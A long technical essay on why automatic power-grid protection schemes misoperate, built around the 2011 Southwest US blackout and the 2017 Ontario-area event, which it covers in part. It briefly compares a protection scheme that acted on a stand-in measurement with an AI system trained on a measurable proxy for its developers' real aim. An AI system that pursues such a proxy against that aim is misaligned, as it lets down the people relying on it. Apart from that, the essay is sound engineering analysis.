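# What misoperations of automatic grid protection schemes reveal about autonomous control failures

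## What automatic protection schemes do and what counts as a wrong operation

Automatic protection schemes are control systems that detect a dangerous condition on an electric power grid and respond within seconds without human approval, usually by disconnecting a power station, a transmission line or a block of customers. Grids need them because some disturbances spread faster than a control-room operator can read the alarms. In five disturbances, automatic protection acted wrongly, failed to act or acted to no effect because conditions on the grid differed from those its designers had planned for. These disturbances occurred in the southwestern United States (September 2011), northeastern North America (August 2017), Australia (August 2018), Chile (February 2025), and Spain and Portugal (April 2025). Anyone who gives a machine authority to act alone faces the same difficulty, including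 the builders of AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions with tools or equipment towards a goal, with little human direction).

### Frequency, voltage and spare capacity

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generators must produce what customers consume from moment to moment. In an alternating-current grid, the current changes direction in a regular cycle that repeats 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 times in North America. The frequency of this cycle shows whether supply matches demand, because large generators spin in step with it. When supply drops below demand, the generators make up the difference with energy from their own rotation, which slows them down and lowers the frequency across the whole grid. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and frequency rises.

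Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place. Operators control it mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and its magnetic and electric fields without doing lasting work. Motors, transformers and heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and pull the local voltage down. Capacitors and long, lightly loaded lines supply it and push voltage up. Generators can supply or absorb it. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to correct voltage close to the problem. The remedies for frequency and voltage can also conflict. Cutting off customers helps when frequency is low, but it reduces the load on the lines and so tends to raise voltage.

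When a line trips, meaning that its circuit breakers open, the power it carried shifts at once to the remaining lines, which may overload and trip in turn. Engineers call such a chain of outages a cascade. A cascade can split the grid into islands, separate parts that must each balance their own supply and demand.

The usual safeguard is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any one component. Such a loss is called a contingency. *Special Protection Schemes* (2012), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, limits the term to losses that nobody can predict, so a line out for planned maintenance does not count. ENTSO-E sorts contingencies into normal ones (a single component), exceptional ones (uncommon combinations that planners still prepare for) and out-of-range ones (so rare and severe that designing against them would cost too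 much). After a normal contingency the grid still serves everyone, but it may not survive the next loss. ENTSO-E calls this the alert state, and operators must get the grid out of it without delay.

### Relays and remedial action schemes

The basic protective device is the relay, which measures current, voltage or frequency and compares the reading with a set limit. If the reading crosses the limit, the relay opens a circuit breaker, often after a short delay in case the condition passes. If lightning causes a short circuit on a line, relays at the two ends disconnect that line in roughly a tenth of a second. Ideally, relays disconnect only the faulty component.

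A remedial action scheme disconnects equipment that has nothing wrong with it to save the rest of the grid. One Belgian scheme that ENTSO-E lists immediately disconnects a 1,000-megawatt generating unit when a particular line is lost. Another scheme disconnects customers in Italy when certain lines from Switzerland trip, because the remaining lines would otherwise overload.

The terms for these schemes are used inconsistently. "Remedial action scheme" began as the western North American term, and "special protection system" was common elsewhere on the continent. The two have shared one definition since April 1, 2017, according to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2020). Malmer, Rolander and colleagues (2025), in *Nordic perspective on System Integrity Protection Schemes in relation to capacity allocation*, prefer "system integrity protection scheme", a broader term that also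 covers underfrequency load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers in steps as frequency falls. ENTSO-E classifies schemes by purpose. Its "special protection schemes" respond to particular contingencies that planners foresaw, while its "system protection schemes" make the final attempt to stabilise a grid close to collapse.

These boundaries determine which rules apply to a failure and which statistics include it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the continent's reliability standards. The definition it reviewed in *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) excludes ordinary fault-clearing relays and underfrequency load shedding, as does NERC's proposed replacement. In some of the five disturbances, the automatic protection that failed was one of these excluded types, so North American rules would not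 class it as a remedial action scheme.

### One scheme, step by step

Suppose a power station, similar to an example in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the standard that governs these schemes, has four generating units, each of which either runs at 250 megawatts (MW) or stands idle. Two lines connect the station to the grid, and each can carry 500 MW. With both lines in service, the station can send out all 1,000 MW. But if one line then trips, the other has to carry twice its limit and soon trips as well. Without a remedial action scheme, the N-1 rule would therefore prevent the operator from ever running more than two units. A scheme removes that restriction by tripping units as soon as a line trips.

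| Flow from the station beforehand | Scheme armed? | Action if either line trips | Flow on the remaining line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 MW or less | No | None | 500 MW or less |
| 750 MW | Yes | Trip one unit | 500 MW |
| 1,000 MW | Yes | Trip two units | 500 MW |

The inputs are the measured flow on each line and whether each line's breakers are open or closed. The scheme arms once the flow passes 500 MW, when the controller selects the matching row and holds its action ready. Some schemes arm automatically, and others need an operator to switch them on. The trigger is the event the scheme responds to, here the opening of a breaker on either line. The logic combines the trigger with the arming state, so a line trip at 500 MW leads to no action and the same trip at 750 MW selects one unit. The action is a signal that opens that unit's breaker.

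Engineers work out the responses in this sequence months or years beforehand, using a computer model of the grid, and the table holds their results. The range of conditions they studied is the scheme's design envelope. Vaiman, Hines and colleagues, writing for a task force of the engineering society IEEE in 2013, describe remedial action schemes as designed for "specific foreseen events".

The invented scheme detects an open breaker, which its designers assumed would lead to an overload. It doesn't measure the overload itself. NERC calls such a trigger a proxy, and recommends that analysts check after each operation whether the overload would have happened. The scheme also doesn't check whether tripping the units helped. Engineers call this open-loop control, and they accept it because the grid may not have time to wait for feedback. Other schemes trigger on a measured quantity, such as a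 sudden change in power flow. Their designers don't have to list every breaker that might open, but anything else that produces the same reading will also set the scheme off.

Owners build such schemes for speed and to save money. At the invented station, the scheme doubles the permitted output without a new line. NERC notes that schemes are much quicker and cheaper to install than transmission lines, which may also face physical obstacles or fail to get permits. Some schemes are only stopgaps until a line is ready. NERC's regional figures for 2011 add up to 462 schemes, 192 of them in the western region.

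Malmer and colleagues found that Norway's Statnett has more than 100 schemes, while Finland's Fingrid has fewer than ten. They also estimated the value of the extra capacity by multiplying the megawatts that remedial actions add to a congested line by the market value of one more megawatt there. The total across the Nordic countries was at least €11.5 million for November and December 2024, but this covers all remedial actions counted in the capacity calculation, not only automatic schemes.

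Once the station runs at 1,000 MW, the grid relies on the scheme. If the scheme fails, the outcome is worse than it would have been with no scheme and a 500 MW limit.

### Load shedding and the speed of a frequency fall

Underfrequency load shedding disconnects customers when generation has fallen so far short of demand that nothing else can restore the balance in time. Relays at many substations measure frequency. Some disconnect customers when it drops below a first threshold, and others do so at a lower one. The aim is to reduce demand to match the remaining supply before frequency falls so low that the generators' own protection disconnects them.

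How long the relays have depends on inertia, the resistance of the spinning machines to a change of speed. EirGrid and SONI, in *RoCoF Alternative Solutions Project Phase 2 Report*, explain the effect for the Irish grid: a large generator disconnects, supply falls below demand, frequency starts to fall, and inertia slows the fall. ENTSO-E's *Need for Synthetic Inertia* makes the same point about the first moments after any sudden imbalance. The standard formula for the initial rate of change is

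df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where

- df/dt is the initial rate of change of frequency, in Hz per second;
- f0 is the normal frequency, 50 or 60 Hz;
- ΔP is supply minus demand just after the event, in MW, and so is negative when a generator trips;
- H is the inertia constant, in seconds: the time for which the spinning machines could deliver their full rated output from their energy of rotation alone;
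- S is the combined rating of those machines, in megavolt-amperes, which for this purpose are close enough to MW.

The formula follows from conservation of energy. At normal speed the machines hold energy H × S, and rotational energy varies with the square of speed, so at frequency f they hold H × S × (f/f0)². This energy must change at a rate equal to ΔP. Differentiating the square brings down a factor of 2, so at f = f0 we get 2 × H × S × (df/dt) / f0 = ΔP, which rearranges to the formula.

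Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 10% of its supply, and let S equal the supply before the loss. Ignoring the inertia lost with the generators, frequency begins to fall at 50 × 0.1 / (2 × 5) = 0.5 Hz per second if H is 5 seconds, and at 50 × 0.1 / (2 × 2) = 1.25 Hz per second if H is 2 seconds. Low values of H are becoming more common because solar panels, batteries and most new wind turbines connect through electronic inverters and add little or no spinning mass of the traditional kind. NERC's *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs* (2020) specifically identifies the smaller grids of Texas and Quebec as places this change will affect.

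When frequency falls quickly, a plan can begin its second step before the first has had any effect, so it no longer disconnects demand gradually, as intended. Suppose that a plan disconnects 5% of demand at 49.0 Hz and another 5% at 48.8 Hz, that relays and breakers together need 0.2 seconds, and that no other reserve helps. If frequency falls at 0.5 Hz per second, it reaches 49.0 Hz after two seconds. The first block of customers is off by the time frequency reaches 48.9 Hz, and frequency then falls half as fast until the second block is disconnected. At 1.25 Hz per second, frequency passes 49.0 Hz after 0.8 seconds and 48.8 Hz before the first block is off.

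Vaiman and colleagues count a British event in 2008 as a success for load shedding. Two large generators tripped within two minutes, further units and small generators on local lines followed, and frequency fell to 48.795 Hz before load shedding stopped the decline. Customers had their supply back within about 20 to 40 minutes. The relays disconnected only 1.5% of demand, which was enough that day, but the operator had expected 6.5%. The task force attributes the gap to the accuracy of the relays. Distributed generation, meaning small generators such as rooftop solar panels on local distribution lines, can also cause a shortfall. A relay that disconnects a neighbourhood at noon also disconnects its panels, and the loss of their output offsets part of the reduction in demand.

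### Misoperation, dependability and security

In North America, a misoperation is essentially a protection system's failure to operate as intended. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, quotes this as the definition in use. The system either operates when no operation was needed, fails to operate when one was needed, or operates too slowly.

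These failures involve two separate qualities. Dependability is the likelihood that a scheme acts when it should, and security, which here has nothing to do with hackers, is the likelihood that it does not act when it should not. Designers can often increase one by accepting less of the other. Suppose several relays fail independently, and each has, on any given occasion, a 1% chance of failing to act when needed and a 1% chance of acting when not needed.

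| Arrangement | Fails to act when needed | Acts when not needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adding a third relay and having the three vote improves both dependability and security, and NERC recommends considering such voting where both matter. For schemes that guard only against extreme events, it advises designers to favour security, because the event is rare but an unwanted trip could happen any day. The benefit of voting depends on the relays failing independently. Voting protects against one broken relay, but if an engineer has given all three the same unsuitable threshold, they will all make the same error.

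### Three ways for an operation to go wrong

The invented station is again at 1,000 MW when one line trips, but a dead communication link keeps the signal from reaching the generators, and no unit trips. Alternatively, two units trip while both lines are healthy. In both cases the scheme departed from its settings. A mistyped threshold also counts as a departure, at least if the scheme is judged against the setting that engineers studied and approved, even though the relay correctly applied the number in its memory. In all three cases, someone can find the defect and repair it.

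Now suppose the owner has added a third 500 MW line since the original study and nobody has updated the scheme. When one line trips, the other two could carry the full 1,000 MW, but the scheme still trips two units, as the table directs. If the rest of the grid is already short of power, losing 500 MW may lower frequency enough to start load shedding. This is a wrong operation as designed, one that follows the scheme's settings exactly and still harms the grid. Because every component worked, replacing parts will not prevent it from happening again.

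In a third case, a storm takes out both lines within a fraction of a second. The scheme trips two units, again as set, but the remaining units must shut down anyway because the station no longer has any path to the grid. Tripping the two units does no damage, but it is useless because the scheme cannot compensate for the loss of both lines.

NERC requires the owner of a remedial action scheme to check four things after every operation: whether grid conditions properly triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it was effective, and whether it had any unintended or adverse effect. These checks distinguish the three cases. With the dead link, the scheme did not respond as designed. It did respond as designed in the other two cases, but it had an adverse effect with the extra line and was ineffective in the storm.

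In 2013 NERC proposed defining a misoperation of these schemes broadly, to include failure to operate, unnecessary operation, unintended system response and failure to mitigate the problem. Owners would have had to analyse and correct all four, but report only the first two for reliability statistics. They would not have had to report a scheme's failure to arm itself unless it led to a misoperation. The published failure rate would therefore have excluded a scheme that caused a blackout while operating according to its settings, even though its owner would have had to correct it.

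## Southwestern United States, September 2011: two schemes that followed their settings and spread a blackout

On September 8, 2011, two automatic schemes in southern California operated as their owners had set them and helped turn the loss of one transmission line into a blackout that reached from Arizona to the Pacific coast and into Mexico. About 2.7 million customers, or at least five million people, lost power, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) for Southern California Edison, the utility that owned one of the schemes. The disturbance lasted 11 minutes, but some customers were without power for 12 hours. In an eight-month joint inquiry, FERC and NERC staff reconstructed more than 100 events from high-speed recordings and replayed them in a computer model of the grid.

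Under the N-1 rule, the grid should have survived the loss of any single line. This line had tripped as recently as July 7 without starting a cascade.

### The routes into San Diego

San Diego generated only part of the power it used and imported the rest by two main routes. One came from the east over a chain of 500-kilovolt (kV) lines, including the Hassayampa-North Gila line in Arizona. The other, Path 44, came from the north over five 230 kV lines that started at the San Onofre nuclear power station, on the coast. A weaker route ran between them through the lower-voltage networks of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a public utility in the desert valleys of southeastern California, and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency. Power divides among all the paths open to it, so whenever a main route failed, part of its flow crossed IID's network on the way to San Diego.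 Mexico's Baja California grid, which is not connected to the rest of the country's grid, depended on two lines from the San Diego grid.

It was 115°F (46°C) in IID's territory, and demand there was close to its summer peak. Owners had begun their autumn maintenance, and more than 600 MW of generation just south of IID's network was offline. IID's study for the day used a summer-peak model in which those units were running, so it did not show that losing the Arizona line would overload two of IID's own transformers enough for their relays to trip them. The main routes appeared to have spare capacity two minutes before the disturbance, with the Arizona line at 78% of its limit and Path 44 at 59%.

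### Eleven minutes on Path 44

At the North Gila substation, a technician for the line's owner, Arizona Public Service, was following a written list of steps to take a bank of capacitors out of service. He wrote the completion time for step 6 in the space for step 8, and after some conversations about getting help with a later task, he resumed at step 9. Step 8 would have given the current a path around the capacitors. When he cranked the next switch open without that path in place, an arc formed and lengthened until it connected two of the line's three phases. Relays correctly responded to the short circuit by disconnecting the line in 43 milliseconds, at 15:27:39.

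The line had been carrying 1,391 MW. About 77% of that moved immediately to Path 44, according to NERC's *Pacific Southwest Disturbance* (2012), and the rest went through the desert networks.

From then on, San Diego's supply depended on the current in Path 44. Edison's scheme at San Onofre would open all five lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. Power in a three-phase line is √3 × voltage × current, so 8,000 amps at 230 kV is about 3,190 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or roughly 3,100 MW. Losing the Arizona line alone raised the current to 5,900 amps. Most of the later figures in this table appear in FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012).

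| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards (amps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa-North Gila line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:27:49 | A generator trips at La Rosita, Mexico | 6,200 |
| 15:28:16 | Two Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600, rising to 6,700 |
| 15:32:10 | Ramon transformer trips | Up to 7,800, then 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Gila transformers trip near Yuma, Arizona | 7,400 |
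| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power station trip around Yuma | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | El Centro-Pilot Knob line trips | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | S Line scheme trips 432 MW of generation at La Rosita | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | S Line scheme trips the S Line | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | San Onofre scheme opens Path 44 | 0 |

The cascade began at Coachella Valley, where two IID transformers, each with a normal rating of 150 MVA, linked the 230 kV grid to IID's 92 kV network. The loss of the Arizona line raised the load on each to 130% of that rating, and IID had set the relays to trip at 127%. These relays trip sooner when the overload is larger. They tripped one transformer after 37.5 seconds and the other after 38.2 seconds, which was too little time for an operator to do anything useful.

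Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, IID's control-room software, which calculates the effects of losing a given component, showed that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other beyond its trip point. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) for IID, the operator had checked the software at the start of his shift but was not monitoring it, and it had no audible alarm. Starting local generators at that point would have reduced the load on both transformers. However, the inquiry found no sign that IID would have acted even if he had seen the result. IID's practice was to start gas turbines only after a transformer failed, and the turbines need about ten minutes to reach full output.

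An incorrect setting then delayed the cascade by about four minutes. IID had intended the relay on another transformer, at Ramon, to trip at 120% of the normal rating, but it was set to 207%. At 120%, Ramon would have tripped almost immediately after Coachella Valley, but it stayed in service until 15:32:10. When it tripped, voltage in IID's northern network collapsed, and 444 MW of demand was lost along with several generators and lines. Transformers around Yuma overloaded next. Each loss removed another part of the desert route, so more of the region's supply had to come down Path 44.

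Operators at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which manages most of the state's transmission grid, could see that Path 44 had exceeded its operating limit of 2,500 MW. They believed they had 30 minutes to correct this and called on generators that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start. FERC later found that not all the operators on duty knew about the 8,000 amp threshold. CAISO had no alarm for it, and neither did the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which then oversaw reliability across the western grid. WECC's operators also expected the Arizona line back within minutes, because its owner had told them so. But a relay would have blocked the reconnection, because the voltage cycles at the two ends of the open line were about 72 degrees apart and the relay allowed no more than 60.

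San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), the city's utility, estimated afterwards that its operators could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers by hand in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told them they needed to. By the formula above, this would have reduced the current on Path 44 by about 600 amps. The current was about 8,700 amps when the San Onofre scheme operated, so this measure alone would probably have fallen slightly short. A different response from the S Line scheme would have made a larger difference.

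### The S Line scheme: line flow as a stand-in for transformer load

The S Line is a 230 kV line from the Imperial Valley substation, which IID and SDG&E own jointly, to IID's El Centro substation. Power stations at La Rosita in Mexico feed into the Imperial Valley substation. The scheme measured the flow on the line towards El Centro. It tripped some of the La Rosita generators if the flow passed 269 MW, and the line itself if the flow passed 289 MW.

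IID and SDG&E installed the scheme for two reasons. First, new power stations at Imperial Valley might send more power up the S Line than El Centro's only transformer between 230 kV and 161 kV could handle. Second, a double failure at the Miguel substation, on the 500 kV route to San Diego, would divert power into IID's network. In both situations, Imperial Valley generates more power than its working lines can safely carry, so tripping some of that generation relieves the S Line.

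By 2011 neither reason still applied. SDG&E had rearranged the Miguel substation and changed another scheme there. IID had installed a second transformer at El Centro, which stepped power directly down from 230 kV to 92 kV. IID kept the S Line scheme anyway, but now said its purpose was to protect a 161/92 kV transformer inside the same substation.

When everything arriving on the S Line had to pass through one transformer, the flow on the line equaled the load on the transformer, so the scheme could protect the transformer by limiting the line flow. With a second transformer, the flow divided between the two. A reading of 269 MW on the line then meant much less than 269 MW through either one, and the exact share depended on conditions elsewhere in the network. (Developers who train an AI system on a measurable proxy for their real aim run a similar risk.) When the scheme operated on September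 8, the 161/92 kV transformer was at 38% of its normal rating. It could have carried more than four times as much before its own overload relay tripped at 178%.

The scheme's remedy was also wrong for the conditions. After the El Centro-Pilot Knob line tripped at 15:37:55, the S Line was the only remaining supply for IID's southern network, so it carried whatever IID's customers drew beyond the output of local generators. Tripping power stations at La Rosita could not reduce that demand, and replacement power had to come from somewhere else. Four seconds later the flow was above 289 MW and the scheme tripped the line. This left IID an island without enough generation, and it lost the rest of its load. FERC records that IID lost 929 MW in all.

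San Diego had been depending on the generators that the scheme tripped. Path 44 was by then the only link to the rest of the western grid, so it had to carry the power to replace all 432 MW. At 230 kV, that is about 1,080 amps, and the recorded rise was about 1,100.

The scheme was designed for a surplus of generation at Imperial Valley, but it operated during a shortage because both conditions can produce the same reading on the S Line. All its parts worked and it tripped at the settings IID had prescribed, so the wrong operation came from the design.

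A review might have caught the problem, but no single organisation was clearly responsible for one. IID chose the settings. SDG&E installed them and checked them against its own protection, but the inquiry found no sign that anyone had checked them against the transformer relays at El Centro. WECC classed the scheme as local area protection, which it did not review periodically.

### The San Onofre scheme and the "Safety Net" class

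When the El Centro-Pilot Knob line tripped, the current on Path 44 passed 8,000 amps and started a timer at San Onofre. The timer ran for 26 seconds. At 15:38:21.2 the scheme opened all five lines at once and cut off an import of about 3,400 MW.

Edison had never studied what this would do. It also had no operating experience to learn from because, according to FERC, conditions had never before crossed the scheme's threshold. Edison had labelled the scheme a "Safety Net", WECC's term for protection against unlikely events outside normal planning that could otherwise bring down the whole system. WECC did not count Safety Nets as remedial action schemes, and Edison did no study because it believed the label exempted the scheme from one. It also did not submit the scheme to WECC's review committee.

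WECC's guideline called for a review of any Safety Net whose unintended operation would cause a cascade. But an owner had to study a scheme to learn whether it met that condition, and Edison took the Safety Net label to mean that no study was needed.

The argument for lighter treatment of such schemes holds only if the threshold is reached when the grid is already beyond saving. Planners cannot list every extreme event, and a crude separation may save part of a grid that is about to collapse anyway, with little added harm. But Edison had no analysis showing that its 8,000-amp threshold met this condition, and the inquiry's simulations later indicated that it did not.

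Edison had not foreseen that the separation would also trip San Onofre's two nuclear units. The units stayed connected to Edison's grid in the north, but the sudden change in power flow briefly sped up their turbines, and the turbine controls that guard against overspeed tripped both units about six seconds after the lines opened. Edison had not checked the scheme against these controls or against SDG&E's load shedding, and FERC and NERC found Edison in violation on both counts.

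The nuclear trips did not worsen San Diego's position, because the separation had already disconnected it from the plant. By luck, they helped the rest of the western grid, which had too much generation after suddenly losing 3,400 MW of demand. Losing San Onofre's roughly 2,300 MW removed most of the surplus. Edison needed 87 hours to restore the generation it lost that day.

### Why load shedding did not save the island

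San Diego, Baja California and what remained of the Yuma area now formed an island. Generators in San Diego and Baja California had been producing about 4,200 MW before the disturbance, but nearly 600 MW of that had since tripped. The loss of 3,400 MW of imports therefore instantly removed roughly half of the island's supply. Frequency fell from 60 Hz to about 57.4 Hz in the first 0.7 seconds, a rate of nearly 4 Hz per second.

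SDG&E's underfrequency load shedding relays disconnected nine blocks of customers within 1.3 seconds of the separation, cutting about 3,080 MW, or up to 75% of the utility's load. Frequency briefly stopped falling at about 57.2 Hz, but at that level the generators had begun to disconnect automatically.

Baja California's load shedding had disconnected 512 MW of demand by 15:38:21.901. Four milliseconds later, the first of three Mexican generators tripped, and their loss removed 459 MW of generation. Smaller units producing about 130 MW tripped half a second later. Baja California had lost more generation than demand, so its imports from San Diego rose from about 440 MW to about 520 MW, whereas load shedding is meant to reduce them. Mexico's state utility told the inquiry that it had designed its program for a "southern WECC island", a different part of the grid from the one that had just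 separated.

In San Diego, three generators had protection that tripped them if frequency stayed below 57.3 Hz for 0.75 seconds. Frequency had levelled off at 57.2 Hz, so they tripped. Together with a smaller unit that also tripped, they removed another 570 MW of generation. The remaining lines to Mexico and Yuma opened at about the same time, leaving three smaller islands. Frequency then fell below 57 Hz, where most of the other generators were set to trip, and by 15:38:38, about 17 seconds after the separation, all three islands had blacked out.

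SDG&E shed its last block of load at about 57.25 Hz, after frequency had fallen below the trip settings of several generators. In a slower decline, shedding the early blocks might have stopped the fall before it got that far.

SDG&E's analysis after the blackout concluded that load shedding should have saved its system. The analysis was flawed because it used the standard model for the western grid, which left out some of what happened.

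| | Standard model | Figures that reproduced the collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load shed in San Diego | 2,760 MW | 3,080 MW |
| Load shed in Baja California | 900 MW | 520 MW |
| Generation tripped in Baja California before the ties opened | None | 589 MW |
| Generation tripped in San Diego after the ties opened | None | 1,000 MW |

When the inquiry's modelling team used the figures on the right, the simulated frequency closely followed the recorded collapse. Testing the island beforehand with the standard model would have given a reassuring result.

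### Replaying the day with one thing changed

The inquiry team tuned its model to match the recordings up to the moment of separation, until flows on the most important lines were generally within 5% or 10 MVA of the measurements. This makes its simulations of the S Line scheme somewhat more credible, because they concern a few seconds just before the separation.

| Action of the S Line scheme | Current on Path 44 | Does the San Onofre scheme operate? |
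| --- | --- | --- |
| Trips generation, then the line (what happened) | About 8,700 amps | Yes |
| Trips only the line | About 7,730 amps | Probably not |
| Trips only generation | Above 8,000 amps | Yes |
| Takes no action | Above 8,000 amps | Yes |

Even if the S Line scheme had stayed idle, Path 44 would have remained above the threshold and separated, so it is too strong to say that the scheme alone blacked out San Diego. The damage came from tripping the generators. Had the scheme tripped only the line, IID would still have collapsed, but San Diego would no longer have had to supply IID and would have kept the 432 MW from La Rosita. The margin was thin, at 270 amps out of 8,000. The inquiry's staff wrote in one place that the San Onofre scheme "might not have operated" in that case, and in another that it would not have.

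They also simulated September 8 without the San Onofre separation. In the simulation, San Diego and Baja California kept power, with acceptable voltages and minor overloads near the nuclear plant. This result is the main evidence that crossing the 8,000-amp threshold did not mean the grid was already lost.

The inquiry's findings contradict each other about Yuma. Finding 20 states that Yuma would have kept its power if the separation scheme had not operated, but Finding 23 lists Yuma with IID as an area that would have collapsed anyway. The inquiry staff did not explain the difference. In a related simulation, the S Line scheme trips only the line, so Path 44 stays closed and Yuma probably survives. This favours Finding 20 but does not settle the question, because it is a different run. The conclusion for San Diego is the same in both findings.

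The team also simulated the San Onofre scheme operating by accident on an ordinary day, with no other line out and nothing overloaded. They opened Path 44 in the model, which forced all imports to arrive from the east over the 500 kV route, and then raised San Diego's demand step by step. Each increase loaded those lines more heavily and lowered the voltage further. Voltage settles at a lower level after each such increase until demand exceeds what the lines can deliver at any voltage, and then it collapses.

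Collapse became likely once SDG&E's load exceeded 3,500 MW. In 2010 the load was above that level for 851 hours, about 10% of the year. In any of those hours, a false signal or a faulty relay at San Onofre could have blacked out San Diego and Baja California even if the rest of the grid was working normally. The simulation did not estimate how likely such a fault was, and none is known to have happened. But it showed that unintended operation could cause a major blackout, so under WECC's guideline the scheme had needed a review all along.

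### The owners' reasons, the penalties and the schemes afterwards

Edison had relied on the Safety Net label. IID had set the transformer relays at Coachella Valley tightly because the transformers were rare and expensive, and it wanted to protect them from damage. It had aimed for 120% of the normal rating and took the nearest value the relay offered, 127%. A NERC standard already required at least 150% for transformers like these, but only if they counted as part of the bulk grid. WECC did not count the Coachella Valley units because their lower-voltage side was below 100 kV. As with both schemes, a classification had kept the transformers out of studies that might have revealed the danger.

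FERC settled with six organisations, and Energy Policy Update's *Feds settle on final 2011 Southwest blackout penalty* (2015) lists the amounts for the first five. The last and largest settlement, with WECC, came in May 2015, according to FERC (2015).

| Organisation | Part in the event | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona Public Service | Owned the line that tripped first | $3.25 million |
| IID | Owned the Coachella Valley transformers and set the S Line scheme | $12 million |
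| Southern California Edison | Owned the San Onofre scheme | $650,000 |
| Western Area Power Administration | Ran part of the desert network | None |
| CAISO | Managed Path 44 | $6 million |
| WECC | Oversaw reliability across the western grid | $16 million |

The penalties total $37.9 million, but part of that went into grid improvements. IID, for example, paid $3 million to the US Treasury and NERC and had to invest the other $9 million in reliability measures beyond what the standards required. Edison and IID neither admitted nor denied the violations. SDG&E, which operated the S Line scheme with IID's settings, was not among the six.

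Edison's penalty was the smallest of the five, even though its scheme made the cut that blacked out San Diego. FERC and NERC had found it in breach of one requirement, the duty to coordinate its protection with other systems. They found IID in breach of ten, mostly in planning and operations, and IID had a record of earlier violations. CAISO's case directly concerned the scheme. Utility Dive reported that FERC's staff and NERC concluded that CAISO had failed to monitor the current on Path 44 properly or take other action to avert the separation.

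The inquiry made 27 recommendations, and WECC responded with 51 activities that ran until 2015, according to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*. WECC had already widened its definition of a remedial action scheme on October 1, 2011, three weeks after the blackout, to include Safety Nets and local area protection, which brought both schemes within the class it reviewed. NERC later tightened the standards for schemes across the continent.

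For the San Onofre scheme, the inquiry urged Edison and CAISO to check promptly whether an accidental operation posed an unacceptable risk, and to consider switching the scheme off until they knew. The inquiry did not believe the grid would be less reliable without the scheme. The nuclear units closed permanently in June 2013, which ended the problem with their turbine controls but not the problem with San Diego's load shedding. For the S Line scheme, the inquiry asked the owners to revisit the design and questioned whether they still needed it. By August 2014 FERC described the scheme as something the line had "at the time of the event", which suggests that it had changed since then but does not confirm it.

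IID also said it would raise its transformer relay settings at Coachella Valley to 150% and move another transformer there to share the load. At Ramon, it corrected the setting from a mistaken 207% to the intended 120%. The inquiry objected that the lower setting would leave operators less time in a similar emergency and make another cascade more likely.

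## Northeastern North America, August 2017: a scheme partly disabled without anyone knowing

In a blackout in northeastern North America on August 10, 2017, a small relay in the wrong position caused a healthy 500 kV line to trip and kept a remedial action scheme from responding to the loss. The scheme suited the conditions but had one false input, whereas the S Line scheme in California six years earlier had received correct readings but had an outdated design. NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse*, published in October 2018, is the main account of the 2017 blackout. It identifies the lines by letter and does not name their owner.

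The owner was probably Hydro One, the main transmission utility in Ontario. Sudbury.com's *Power knocked out for 74000 in the northeast*, dated August 10, reported that 74,877 people in northeastern Ontario lost power from Hydro One on a warm, nearly windless day. The date and region fit NERC's lesson, which came from the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, whose area includes Ontario. But the news story appeared before Hydro One had found a cause, and NERC gives no customer count to check against the story's figure.

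### The relay position

A disconnect switch isolates a line so that people can work on it safely. A crew at Station A was preparing to replace the switch on Line A, which would take a month. They installed a temporary bypass around the switch to keep the line in service during the work.

Protective relays need to detect whether a switch like this is open or closed. They do this through auxiliary contacts, small electrical contacts that move with the switch. An auxiliary contact multiplier relay copies this signal to several devices, so an error in the multiplier reaches all of them.

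With the bypass in place, Line A would stay connected whatever happened to the switch, so the protection equipment had to keep treating the switch as closed. A protection technician set out to hold the multiplier in the closed position. Switches are usually open when a line is out for work, so the technician assumed this one was open and toggled the multiplier. The switch was actually closed, because clearances at the site made it easier to remove that way. The multiplier had presumably been showing the correct position, so toggling it would have made it wrongly show the switch as open.

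The technician had not checked the switch itself or the "open" and "closed" labels on the multiplier. When Line A went back into service in the early hours of August 10, the switch was closed but the protection equipment registered it as open.

### One false input and two layers of protection

The first consequence involved stub bus protection. When a line is out of service, operators often keep the breakers beside it closed so that the rest of the station stays connected. This leaves a short dead end of live conductor between the breakers and the open switch. *Simplifying and Improving Protection of Temporary and Unusual Bus Configurations* (Labuschagne, Fischer and Kasztenny, 2014) calls this dead end a stub bus. No load current can flow into it, so a large current there means a short circuit, and a relay can protect the stub with a single current threshold.

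That test fails if the switch is closed, because the line's normal load then passes the same measuring point. One relay manufacturer's *Application manual* describes a stub function that is active only when the switch is open, and GE instructs engineers to block its version at other times. Relying on the switch's reported position was therefore ordinary practice.

The second consequence was that the remedial action scheme, which used the same switch position, stopped monitoring for the loss of Line A. It did so because a switch that stays open for more than a second indicates that the line is already out. NERC notes that the scheme responded as designed.

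| | Switch registered as closed (true) | Switch registered as open (false) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stub bus protection | Off | On |
| Heavy flow on Line A | Treated as load | Treated as a major fault |
| Scheme's detection of a Line A loss | On | Off after one second |
| Scheme's response if Line A trips | Trips the selected lines, generation and load | None |

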